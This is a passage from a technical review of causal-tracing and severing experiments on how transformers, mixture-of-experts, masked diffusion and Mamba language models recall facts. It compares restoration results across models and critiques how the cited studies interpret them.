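Here *H* is the output of one module at one token. One forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and a single backward pass to compute the gradients give an estimate for every module at every token.

The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly between the two values, which can be far from true when the difference is large. Suppose that *L* = (*x* − 3)², where *x* is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Actually restoring *x* lowers *L* from 4 to 0. The gradient at *x* = 1 is −4, so the estimated change is −4 × 2 = −8, twice the true change.

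In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models that underlie image-reading systems. The text-only comparison included Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, which Google trained on both images and text from the start. For each model, they used 100 questions it had answered correctly, such as who invented a named object.

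Venhoff and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and corrupted predictions as their measure *L*. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. It reflects changes in the whole prediction, not only in the probability of the correct answer. They adjusted the noise for each model until this divergence was close to 2, which took noise of two standard deviations for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B.

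In all of the models, restoring activations helped recover the fact at two sites, one in the early layers at the subject tokens and the other in the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. Both MLPs and attention contributed at each site. This extends the two-site pattern to Gemma, for which there seems to be no published trace that restores MLPs and attention separately.

The result is weaker evidence of what each type of module contributes. Venhoff and colleagues combined the scores for all the subject tokens, so early attention at the first token of a name counts as much as early attention at the last. They also took absolute values, so a high score shows that a module's output matters, but not whether its clean value would move the prediction towards the clean one or away from it. The early attention in the Llama results therefore does not contradict the finding that MLPs dominate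 at the *last* subject token in LLaMA models.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested three image-reading systems built on Llama models. These systems often failed on questions that the original Llama model could answer when it received the subject's name as text. For each pair of models, the researchers took 100 questions that only the Llama model had answered correctly and copied its early MLP outputs at the name into the image-reading system. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

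This supports the view that early MLP outputs in Llama carry usable information about a subject. Venhoff and colleagues used a gradient estimate to choose where to insert the outputs, but they measured recovery from the models' actual answers. They did not copy attention outputs in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of module matters more.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many parallel MLPs, called experts, which may be smaller. A small network called a router selects a few experts for each token. The layer's MLP output is the weighted sum of those experts' outputs, which is added to the residual stream, and the experts that contribute to it can change from one token to the next.

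Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, traced two such models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B. They used 256 CounterFact prompts for each model, half to choose a layer and an expert and half to test the choice. They added noise of three standard deviations to the subject and measured the logit of the true answer minus that of the false alternative. For example, the true answer to "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" was "Virginia" and the false alternative was "Milan".

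One experiment on mixture-of-experts transformers restored the experts' combined output at the last prompt token, one layer at a time. A second experiment restored the contribution of a single expert in the chosen layer. That contribution is the change in the combined output when the expert is removed and the router's choices are left unchanged.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 32 |
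| Experts per layer / chosen for each token | 128 / 8 | 8 / 2 |
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Gain from restoring all experts in that layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Chosen expert's gain minus that of other active experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

The gains are in logits. A gain of 0.901 means restoration made the true answer about two and a half times as likely relative to the false one.

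In Qwen3, expert 69 alone accounted for about half of layer 44's effect. The expert's effect depended on the fact, since the gain of 0.463 became a loss of 0.032 when Lu and colleagues inserted its contribution from a different prompt. But restoring this expert never made the correct answer the model's top prediction.

Mixtral had no comparable expert. The expert Lu and colleagues selected did worse than the layer's other active expert, although the pair the router chose did better than other pairs by 0.303 on average. A strong effect of a whole layer can therefore come from one recurring expert or from a combination of experts.

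In a mixture-of-experts model, noise can also change which experts process a token, whereas an ordinary transformer applies the same MLP to the clean and damaged vectors. In 70 of the 128 Mixtral test prompts, damaging the subject changed at least one of the two experts that the router chose at the last token in layer 19. Restoring the experts' combined output reverses the effect of this change as well as the effect of the damaged input. A trace of the early site would need to control for the same problem at the subject tokens.

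Lu and colleagues did not restore anything at the subject, and they did not restore attention outputs. Their results therefore cannot show whether MLPs dominate the early site in Qwen3 or Mixtral, or whether Qwen3 shares the early attention effect of Qwen2.5. No one seems to have published a trace of the early site in any mixture-of-experts model, or a trace that compares attention with MLPs in the versions of Qwen3 that have a single MLP per layer.

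## Restoration experiments on masked diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models can use the words on both sides of a token, but restoration experiments show much the same early site in them as in GPT models. Park and Jo traced LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B and found that the main effects came from early to middle MLPs at the last subject token and from upper-layer attention at the answer position. The early peak was much lower than in comparable LLaMA and Qwen models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) also reports a strong early MLP effect in LLaDA, along with an attention effect concentrated in the first layer.

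### How masked diffusion models produce text

LLaDA uses LLaMA-style layers and Dream uses Qwen2.5 layers, so each layer still adds one attention output and one MLP output to the residual stream. Both models differ from LLaMA and Qwen2.5 in how they are trained, which positions attention can reach, and how they generate an answer.

During training, mask tokens replace a random share of the text, from almost none to all of it, and the model learns to predict the hidden tokens. To answer a prompt, the model starts with the prompt followed by a row of mask tokens. At each step it predicts a token for every masked position, fills in those where it is most confident, and runs again on the partly completed text. It may fill in the last token of an answer before the first.

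LLaDA's attention is bidirectional, so when LLaDA processes "Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", it can use both "is in downtown" and the mask tokens that follow.

LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary next-word predictor, and was trained further on masked text.

### Adapting the clean, corrupted and restored runs

Park and Jo appended eight mask tokens to each prompt and measured the probability of the correct answer at the first of them. They used only facts that the model answered correctly with a single token. The number of masks matters because the subject tokens attend to them, so adding or removing one slightly changes the vector at "Needle". Park and Jo chose eight so that the prompt would resemble the input during ordinary generation.

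They took the measurement in a single pass, before the model had filled in any masks, because tracing over several steps would mix the contributions of different passes. The rest of the procedure, including noise of three standard deviations, was the same as in their LLaMA and Qwen traces.

In a bidirectional model, corrupting the subject also affects the tokens before it, so restoring those tokens may recover part of the answer, whereas in a causal model restoring them has no effect.

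Guo and colleagues corrupted the prompt with mask tokens instead of noise. They masked only the answer in the clean run, and both the subject and the answer in the corrupted run. Masks appeared throughout the model's training, so this method avoids the unfamiliar embeddings that make noise a questionable way to corrupt a prompt. Both studies report the normalised indirect effect.

### A lower peak than in LLaMA and Qwen

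Park and Jo compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models in each pair have about the same number of parameters and layers.

To check whether the diffusion models had lower peaks only because they were less confident, Park and Jo compared each pair within the same nine ranges of clean probability. These contain 548 facts for LLaDA, 835 for LLaMA, 621 for Dream and 676 for Qwen. Four of the ranges show the pattern:

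| Clean probability | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 59% | 23% | 74% | 45% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The percentages are the highest average recovery at the early site. Across the nine confidence ranges, LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41 to 72% as high as Qwen's. Confidence therefore does not explain the gap, although the gap was smallest for the most confident answers.

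Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. A low peak at one token does not show where the rest of the information is, but results from Guo and colleagues suggest that much of it is at the other subject tokens. When they restored the complete vectors at *all* subject tokens in LLaDA, they recovered about 70 to 90% of the lost probability through most of the network. This fits bidirectional attention, which lets every token of a name draw on the whole name. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies damaged the subject in different ways.

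Gradient-based estimates also support the location of the early site. Park and Jo used gradients to estimate the importance of each MLP output, and the resulting ranking of layers closely matched the one from tracing, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream.

The evidence about the late site is less clear. At the masked answer position, Guo and colleagues measured an attention effect of only about 0.12 in LLaDA's last few layers and an MLP effect that peaked around layer 27 of 32. They agree with Park and Jo that the decisive information reaches that position late, but their results give weaker support for attention's main role there.

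### What the early and late MLP figures measure in LLaDA

Guo and colleagues used 550 facts from CounterFact and restored the MLP outputs at all subject tokens in either the early layers (0 to 8) or the late layers (18 to 25). The average indirect effect was 0.917 for the early layers and 0.207 for the late layers. If the probability of "Seattle" were 0.60 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, effects of this size would raise the corrupted-run probability to about 0.55 with the early layers restored and 0.16 with the late layers restored.

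Restoring complete vectors hardly distinguishes the early layers (0.946) from the late ones (1.012), because these vectors carry forward the results of earlier layers. The MLPs were therefore tested separately. Restoring attention outputs gave at most 0.389, even when every layer was restored.

The 0.917 effect is a joint effect of nine layers over the whole subject, so it is not comparable to Park and Jo's single-token peaks. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. The joint effect also does not show that these MLPs store the facts, because their clean outputs may only help the model identify the hidden subject.

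Guo and colleagues also restored different parts of the early block:

| What they restored at the subject tokens | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 attention | 0.238 |
| Layer 0 MLP | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Layer 0 attention and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

They propose that attention in layer 0 prepares a description of the subject and the question, which the following MLPs use to look up the fact. The figures are compatible with this sequence but do not establish it. The separate effects of layer 0 attention and the later MLPs add up to 1.019, slightly more than their joint effect, so there is no sign that either needs the other to be restored. This is not strong evidence against the proposal, because the clean MLP outputs already reflect what attention contributed in the clean run.

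### Early attention in Qwen, Dream and LLaDA

Park and Jo found that early attention has a secondary effect in Dream, as it does in Qwen, which they consider consistent with Dream's origin in Qwen. This suggests that further training on masked text did not remove the effect, even though that training changed both the task and the direction of attention.

Guo and colleagues found early attention effects in Dream as well. Over 432 facts, the effect at the subject was about 0.25 in layers 0 to 5 and close to zero from layer 6. But they found an effect of similar size in LLaDA, which did not start from Qwen, so an early attention effect alone does not indicate that a diffusion model started from Qwen. The results for LLaDA may differ because Guo and colleagues masked the subject and restored all of its tokens.

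To find out what layer 0 attention contributes in LLaDA, they restricted which tokens the subject could attend to. The effect remained at 0.199, or 84% of its full size, when the subject tokens could attend only to the words expressing the relation, such as "is in downtown". It fell to 0.049 when the subject tokens could attend only to one another. Early attention in Qwen may assemble a name from its pieces, but this therefore explains only a small part of the contribution in LLaDA. Qwen's subject tokens usually cannot attend to the relation words, because those words come later in the prompt.

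The relation words are visible in the corrupted run too. In layer 0, they supply the same value vectors in both runs, and only the attention weights differ, because the clean subject produces different queries than a row of masks does. The restored output must therefore carry some information about the subject in how it weights the relation words.

### Tracing over several denoising steps

Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, reached a different conclusion about LLaDA. They traced the model over eight generation steps and reported that it lacks the early MLP site found in GPT models. The strongest effects were in the residual stream, in layers 8 to 19 at steps 1 and 2 (counting from 0). MLP and attention outputs had much smaller effects on their own. The researchers attribute the difference from GPT models to the way diffusion models generate text, which is not left to right.

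Their measure differs from the one Park and Jo used. They restored clean values at one layer and one step *k*, then recorded the change in the answer's log-probability at later steps *k'*:

$$\overline{\mathrm{TIE}}(k) = \sum_{k'>k} w_{k,k'}\left(\log P_{\text{restored},k'} - \log P_{\text{corrupted},k'}\right)$$

TIE stands for temporal indirect effect, and the weights *w* shrink as the distance between the two steps grows. The subject remains noisy at every step. Each step begins again from the current tokens, so a restored vector can influence a later step only by changing which tokens the model fills in. The measure excludes the immediate effect on the answer, which the other two studies measured, and any effect of a restoration at the last step.

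The experiment is weak evidence that the early MLP site is absent. It averages over only eight facts from a set of invented author biographies. Yao and colleagues restored the subject tokens together, so they could not test whether the last one matters more than the others. They also restored one module output at a time, which had a negligible effect even in GPT-2 XL, so comparing these outputs with complete residual-stream vectors favours the vectors. The experiment does raise the possibility that the step at which a researcher restores a vector matters, a question that does not arise in a single pass.

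### Left-to-right reading as an explanation of the early site

In a GPT model, the last subject token is the first position with access to the complete name. This could explain why the early site is there, regardless of which modules the model contains. It would also explain the early site Sen Sharma and colleagues found in Mamba, another left-to-right model. If this were the whole explanation, the site should disappear in a bidirectional model, or no longer be concentrated at the last subject token.

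LLaDA is the best test because it was never trained as a left-to-right model. Park and Jo still found its early site at the last subject token, so such a site does not require left-to-right attention. However, the peak was low, so left-to-right attention may make the site sharper.

Dream is a weaker test because its early site could be left over from Qwen2.5's training. *MDPO* (2025), a study of how masked diffusion models generate text, reports that Dream trained on 580 billion tokens with the masked objective, after Qwen2.5 had trained on 18 trillion. Dream also tends to be more confident about earlier masked positions, much like a left-to-right model, while LLaDA favours positions at both ends.

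Park and Jo traced three more diffusion models, but two of these also began as left-to-right models and the third is a later version of LLaDA. The results for GPT-2 Medium and DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model made from it, are still relevant to the explanation. GPT-2 Medium had its strongest early effect at the last subject token, whereas DiffuGPT-m had its strongest effect at the first. In this small, 355-million-parameter model, the preference for the last token disappeared after the change to bidirectional training, but the early effect remained within the subject.

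All of these prompts put the answer at the end, so they still resemble a left-to-right task. Guo and colleagues reversed this in LLaDA for 156 facts by showing the object and masking the subject. In the Space Needle example, the model would have to recover the tower's name from "Seattle", which comes after the gap. The early site moved to the visible object, where MLP outputs had an effect of about 0.9 in layers 0 to 8 and attention had an effect of about 0.45 at layer 0. The words expressing the relation had little effect of their own.

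This is stronger evidence against the explanation than the ordinary prompts provide, because the early site appeared at an entity that comes *after* the missing answer. It suggests that the site forms at the entity the model has to identify, wherever that entity appears. But the reversed prompts provide little evidence about the preference for the last token of a name, because most objects in CounterFact are a single token long.

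It is also uncertain how much bidirectional attention contributes to LLaDA's low peak. LLaDA and LLaMA-3 are similar in size and design, but different teams trained them on different data. A cleaner test would compare two models trained on the same text, differing only in the direction of attention and the training objective that goes with it.

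## Restoration experiments on Mamba

Sen Sharma and colleagues recovered the correct answer in Mamba-2.8b by restoring its residual stream at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, or at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. These are the same two sites as in GPT-2 XL, even though Mamba-2.8b has no attention or MLP layers.

The division between attention and MLPs in transformers carried over only partly to Mamba. The recurrence output *s* had a strong effect only at the late site, as attention does in GPT models. But no part of the Mamba block matched transformer MLPs in having a strong effect only at the early site.

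### Four hundred facts in Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced Mamba-2.8b, then the largest model in the Mamba family, and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size. They used 400 facts from the existing RELATIONS dataset, covering six relations: the city a place is in, a country's capital, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, the location of a company's headquarters, and a product's manufacturer.

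The restoration experiments corrupted each prompt by swapping its subject, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé. The replacement was chosen at random from subjects of the same relation and had to have a different answer. The experiments measured the normalised indirect effect.

They restored the running vector *h* one layer at a time, but restored the outputs inside the Mamba block, and the attention and MLP outputs in Pythia, in windows of ten layers. Restoring one module output at a time in Pythia had shown almost no pattern.

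Ten layers are about a sixth of Mamba-2.8b's 64 blocks but almost a third of Pythia-2.8b's 32 layers. The comparison is therefore better for locating a module's effect than for determining which model has the higher or sharper peak.

### What each state recovered

| Restored state | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba: running vector *h* | Strong | Strong |
| Mamba: block output *o* | Strong | Strong |
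| Mamba: recurrence output *s* | Not strong | Strong |
| Mamba: gate *g* | Very weak, but stronger than at the late site | Very weak |
| Pythia: MLP output | Present | Absent |

In Mamba, restoring the running vector at the last subject token had a strong effect up to about layer 46 and almost none after that. At the last token of the prompt, the effect jumped to 1.0 after layer 46. The information that distinguishes one subject from another therefore seems to move from the subject to the end of the prompt over a few layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that this shift was sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

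The map for *o* looks much like the one for the running vector. We can learn little from this about specialised parts, because *o* is everything a block adds to the residual stream. In a transformer, the sum of the attention and MLP outputs would also have effects at both sites.

The result for *s* is the closest match to a transformer. At the end of the prompt, *s* brings in information from earlier tokens, as attention does at the late site. However, *s* includes the effect of the short convolution as well as the recurrence, and in a prompt as short as "Michael Jordan professionally played" the convolution at the last token may reach "Jordan" directly.

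*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) tested small models on a different task, associative recall, in which a model must return the item paired with a given cue earlier in the text. Causal interventions indicated that Mamba linked cue and item through its short convolutions rather than the state-space recurrence. The strong late effect of *s* in Mamba-2.8b is therefore good evidence that mixing between tokens matters there, but not that the recurrence does the mixing in every prompt.

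*g* could be important despite its weak effect, for at least two reasons. First, subject swaps miss any component that has the same value for both subjects. A gate that opens for any athlete would score zero in a swap between Michael Jordan and Pelé, even if the model needed it to recall the sport. Second, *g* may have an effect only together with *s*.

Sen Sharma and colleagues are not quite consistent about *s* at the early site. Later in the paper, they write that *s* has a strong indirect effect around layers 20 and 21 at the last subject token, but their restoration results show a high effect of *s* only at the late site. The support for an early role comes from their severing experiment, which tests whether the recovery depends on *s*, not whether *s* alone can produce it.

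### A possible reason why *s* is enough at one site only

The block multiplies *s* by *g*, which may explain much of the pattern without any division of labour. The explanation below is reasoned from the Mamba block's equations, not taken from a published result.

The clean and corrupted prompts end with the same word. Restoring the running vector at the last token has little effect before about layer 46, which suggests that the two runs do not yet differ much there in ways that matter for the answer. The gate *g* depends only on this vector, so it may be nearly the same in both runs when the information about the subject arrives. Restoring *s* alone would then give almost the clean product.

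At the last subject token, the words differ between the two runs, so both *s* and *g* receive the wrong input in the first layer. If only *s* is restored, it is still multiplied by a gate computed for Pelé, and if only *g* is restored, it is still applied to Pelé's content.

On this account, *s* could be just as active at the early site as at the late one, but restoration would not detect it. A researcher could check this by measuring how much *g* differs between the two runs at both tokens. If *g* differs as much at the end of the prompt as at the subject, the explanation fails.

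This weakens the comparison with attention at the early site. No gate rescales the attention output of a transformer layer, so gating cannot explain a low score for attention at the last subject token.

### Subtracting the effects of *s* and *g*

Sen Sharma and colleagues asked which weights account for the early site if neither *s* nor *g* does. Their candidate was the output projection, W_o. To isolate its contribution, they calculated a remainder:

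$$R = \mathrm{IE}_o - (\mathrm{IE}_s + \mathrm{IE}_g)$$

At the late site, the effect of *s* cancelled the high effect of *o*. At the early site, it left a clear remainder, larger than the effect of *g*. They took this to confirm that W_o is important for recalling the fact at the last subject token.

A toy case shows why this does not follow. Like the explanation of the gate, it is based on reasoning, not a published result. The block has a single channel, and *s* and *g* are each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. W_o passes on the product of *s* and *g* unchanged, and the indirect effect equals the recovered output.

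| Restored from the clean run | *s* | *g* | Output *o* | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *s* only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *g* only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *o*, or both *s* and *g* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Restoring both states produces the full effect, but restoring either one alone produces none of it. The remainder is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1, so the subtraction assigns the whole effect to W_o, even though W_o is the same in every row and only passes on its input.

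Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace" circuit has the same structure, because restoring its attention head alone also has no effect.

The algebra gives the same answer for any values. Write *s*′ and *g*′ for the corrupted values, and Δ*s* and Δ*g* for the changes that restoration makes. (This Δ is an ordinary difference, not the step size in the recurrence.) For one channel, restoring both states changes the product by

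$$(s' + \Delta s)(g' + \Delta g) - s'g' = g'\,\Delta s + s'\,\Delta g + \Delta s\,\Delta g$$

The first term is the change from restoring *s* alone, and the second is the change from restoring *g* alone. The last term appears only when both change. Subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect therefore leaves the interaction between *s* and *g*, which W_o then maps to the residual stream.

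In fact, restoring *o* is exactly the same intervention as restoring *s* and *g* together, because the block computes *o* from these two states and nothing else. This holds for a window of ten layers as well as for one. The remainder can therefore be written without mentioning W_o:

$$R = \mathrm{IE}_{s\ \text{and}\ g\ \text{together}} - \mathrm{IE}_s - \mathrm{IE}_g$$

Restoring activations cannot separate W_o from its input in this way. Restoring the product of *s* and *g* just before W_o gives the same result as restoring *o*, so the difference between the two is always zero. Testing W_o itself requires changing its weights.

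Part of the remainder may not come from the multiplication, because indirect effects are differences in probability, and probabilities do not add the way logits do. Suppose the correct answer competes with a single alternative and its logit is 5 lower in the corrupted run. Two modules each raise it by 3 when restored. Either one alone lifts the probability from 0.7% to 12%, but together they lift it to 73%. The separate gains add up to about 22 points and the joint gain is about 72, which leaves a remainder of about 50 points even though the two contributions to the logit just add.

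Pythia could serve as a control because it adds its attention and MLP outputs instead of multiplying them. Restoring both outputs together and subtracting the effects of restoring each one separately would give the size of Pythia's remainder. Sen Sharma and colleagues do not report this calculation.

The remainder left by the subtraction at the early site means that *s* and *g* together recover much more of the answer than their separate effects would suggest. The remainder disappears at the late site, which also fits the idea that *g* hardly differs between the runs there, since the interaction term is zero when Δ*g* is zero. Restoration therefore locates the early site in the Mamba block as a whole and gives no good reason to assign it to one part.

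### A linear map from subject to answer

Sen Sharma and colleagues also compared how the two models get from a subject to an answer. Using a method from earlier work on transformers, they replaced this part of the computation with a single linear map plus a constant:

$$F(x) \approx \beta J x + b$$

Here *x* is the vector at the last subject token, and *F* is the model's computation from that vector to the answer for one relation. They estimated *J* and *b* from five example facts and searched for the best layer, scale β and rank of *J*. The map gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and in 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, it did badly on relations with many possible answers.

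This is modest evidence that the two architectures recall facts in similar ways. The totals do not show whether the map worked for the same relations in both, and a score above one half is weaker evidence when a relation has only a few possible answers. The method also treats everything between the subject and the answer as one function, so it cannot show which modules perform the recall.

### Left-to-right prediction as a possible cause

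Mamba and Pythia move information between tokens in very different ways, yet both have an early site at the last subject token. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is due to the task rather than the architecture. The end of the name is when recognising the subject becomes both possible and useful for a left-to-right model. They expect future left-to-right architectures to show a similar early site.

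The reading order explains well why the site does not form earlier. It is less clear why the site does not form later, since every later token can also draw on the complete name. The explanation therefore has to assume that early recognition is useful. In Mamba, it may be useful because memory has a fixed size, and carrying a recognised person forward may be easier than keeping the pieces of the name apart. But transformers do not have this constraint, so it cannot be the common cause.

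The hypothesis is about where the early site appears, not which modules produce it, so it is compatible with MLPs dominating the site in Pythia and no single part dominating it in Mamba. A left-to-right model without an early site would be evidence against it.

Sen Sharma and colleagues had little evidence when they proposed that left-to-right training explains the early site. They had traced only one Mamba model and one transformer, which have more in common than reading order. For example, both add each layer's output to a residual stream. The early site since found in LLaDA, which is not trained left to right, counts against the claim that such training is necessary.

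### Later work on Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and RWKV

No one seems to have repeated the full experiment on Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba (a larger model built from Mamba-1 blocks) or RWKV (another family of recurrent language models). Endy and colleagues studied factual recall in Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, but they blocked information instead of restoring it. A few restoration experiments on Mamba-2 do address parts of the question.

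In *Density Field State Space Models*, Shinde (2026) used a version of Mamba-2 1.3B with most of its weights compressed to one bit. He ran pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is", and swapped their last-token vectors one layer at a time. He then checked whether the swap made "Berlin" more probable than "Paris" in the prompt about France. The order flipped in layers 32 to 36 of 48 for all 45 pairs of ten countries.

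Layers 32 to 36 of 48 in Mamba-2 1.3B are 67 to 75% of the way through the model, which is roughly the depth of the late site in Mamba-2.8b (layer 46 of 64, or 72%). The position is slightly later in a related task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* describes layer 39 of 48 in Mamba-370m as a bottleneck and presents evidence that this layer writes the required name only to the final token.

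Shinde interprets the window as the place where the model retrieves facts. The experiment cannot show this, because he exchanged vectors only at the last token. Earlier layers may have retrieved "Berlin" at the word "Germany", and the window may only mark where that information reaches the last token. The probabilities of the city names were also tiny, between 0.001 and 0.01. Even the uncompressed model did not rank the cities first, so the test does not meet the usual requirement that the model know the answer.

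A comparison of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 suggests that the late site may work differently in the two. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, followed by a new question. In the corrupted prompts, the examples had wrong answers. They then replaced one head's output at the last token with its average from correctly answered examples and measured how much the correct answer recovered.

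This restores information about which relation the prompt asks for, whereas a subject swap restores information about the subject. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues added the averages from the most effective heads to prompts without examples. This improved Mamba-1.4B's answers on tasks that use stored knowledge, but hardly affected Mamba2-1.3B. They speculate that Mamba-2 uses a different mechanism to work out the task.

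Wang and colleagues compared units of very different sizes, though. Mamba-1 does not divide its recurrence into heads, so they treated each layer as one head, whereas a Mamba-2 layer contains many heads. A weak result for single heads in Mamba-2 could mean that the information is spread over several of them.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, report a restoration result on Mamba-2 for Δ, the step size that determines how strongly a token overwrites the memory. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not restore this part of the recurrence. Yarden and colleagues call Δ the selection gate, but it is not the gate *g*. They gave two models, with 8 and 7.3 billion parameters, a request for one person's phone number, followed by a long phonebook. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

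Yarden and colleagues then copied Δ at the ten digits of the number from the run with the word "target" into the run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked phonebook. Copying in the other direction lowered accuracy to the level of the unmarked phonebook. When they copied Δ in progressively more layers, starting from the first, the gains came mainly in the early to middle layers.

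The phone numbers were random digits in the prompt, so this experiment does not test where Mamba-2 stores facts it learned in training, but it shows that Δ can determine whether information survives to the end of a prompt. Unlike restoring *s*, *g* or *o*, restoring Δ at "Jordan" would also change the memory that later tokens in the same layer receive. The traces of Mamba-2.8b may therefore underestimate the recurrence's role at the subject, because they measure only its output at that token, not what it stores for later tokens.

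## Severing experiments: which modules the effect passes through

Severing tests how much of a restored vector's effect depends on the later MLPs or the later attention modules. In all four transformer families that Choe and colleagues compared, the effect at the last subject token depended much more on MLPs than on attention. For Qwen2.5, this appears to conflict with the restoration experiment, where restoring early attention recovered much of the answer. In Mamba-2.8b, the effect at the same token depended on both the recurrence output *s* and the gate *g*.

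Restoring a clean vector is enough to bring back the answer. The model still has to process that vector in its remaining layers, and severing shows which modules in those layers the recovery depends on.

### Severing step by step

Meng and colleagues introduced the experiment for GPT-2 XL, and Gupta and colleagues call it "severed causal tracing". To sever the MLPs at the last subject token, "le" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", a researcher does the following:

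1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every MLP at "le".
2. Run the corrupted prompt again and restore the clean running vector at "le" after layer *l*.
3. In every layer above *l*, overwrite the MLP output at "le" with the stored corrupted output.
4. Measure the probability of "Seattle" and compare it with the result of the same restoration without step 3.

Above layer *l*, the running vector at "le" then follows

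$$h_i^{(k)} = h_i^{(k-1)} + a_i^{(k)} + m_{i,\text{corrupted}}^{(k)} \qquad (k > l)$$

The clean vector still travels up the residual stream. Attention at "le" and every module at later tokens can respond to it. Only the MLPs at "le" produce the same outputs as they would without the restoration.

The result is often given as a drop rate:

$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AIE}_{\text{severed}}}{\mathrm{AIE}}$$

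Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.05 in the corrupted run, 0.38 after an ordinary restoration and 0.12 after the same restoration with the MLPs frozen. Freezing the MLPs then reduces the indirect effect from 0.33 to 0.07, a drop of 79%.

To sever attention, the researcher freezes the attention outputs at "le" instead. This prevents "le" from collecting anything new from the tokens before it, but later tokens can still attend to "le". Severing attention at the subject therefore does not test the late attention that carries the fact to the end of the prompt.

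The effect of severing always shrinks to zero at the top of the network, because restoring the vector after the last layer leaves no later modules to freeze. The useful information is how early the gap between the severed and ordinary results closes.

### GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs in GPT-2 XL, clean vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such transition. A clean vector from a low layer therefore restores the answer only after the middle MLPs process it, whereas a vector from above those layers already contains their results.

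In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-J with 501 facts. Severing the MLPs again produced a large gap from the unsevered curve, which narrowed after layer 8 of 28. Severing attention did not shift the curve.

GPT-J shows the same apparent conflict as Qwen, so the conflict is not specific to Qwen or its design. Restoring GPT-J's earliest attention modules had a strong effect at the last subject token, but when the researchers severed attention, they found that the recovery did not depend on it.

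### LLaMA, Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek distillations

Choe and colleagues first severed modules in layers 0 to 15, where restoration had the strongest effects, and later extended the experiment to all layers and the rest of their 17 models. Severing early MLPs at the last subject token reduced the AIE substantially in every family. In Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek models, severing early attention reduced it much less.

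They then looked more closely at the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated. For this they used the Gini coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L \sum_i x_i}$$

Here *x* is the normalised effect of one layer and *L* is the number of layers. In the earlier example, restoring attention in four successive layers recovers 0, 8, 0 and 0 percentage points. The layer with 8 points differs by 8 from each of the other three, and the double sum includes each pair twice, so the numerator is 48. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, which gives a coefficient of 0.75, the highest possible value for four layers. If each MLP recovers 4 points, all the differences are zero and so is the coefficient.

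Effects of 0, 0.08, 0 and 0 points would also give 0.75, because the coefficient does not measure the size of the effect. For example, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large were the two GPT models without the fairly even distribution that Choe and colleagues found in most GPT and LLaMA models, but GPT-2 Small had no clear early attention effect in the restoration experiment.

The coefficient is also a single number for all the layers together, so it cannot pick out a layer by itself. Choe and colleagues took the layer with the highest concentration, which for attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distillation was the fourth. Severing at the layers they chose gave these results:

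| Model | Drop in AIE, attention severed | Drop in AIE, MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen, 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

The negative value means that the AIE rose very slightly, which with 100 prompts is no different from no change.

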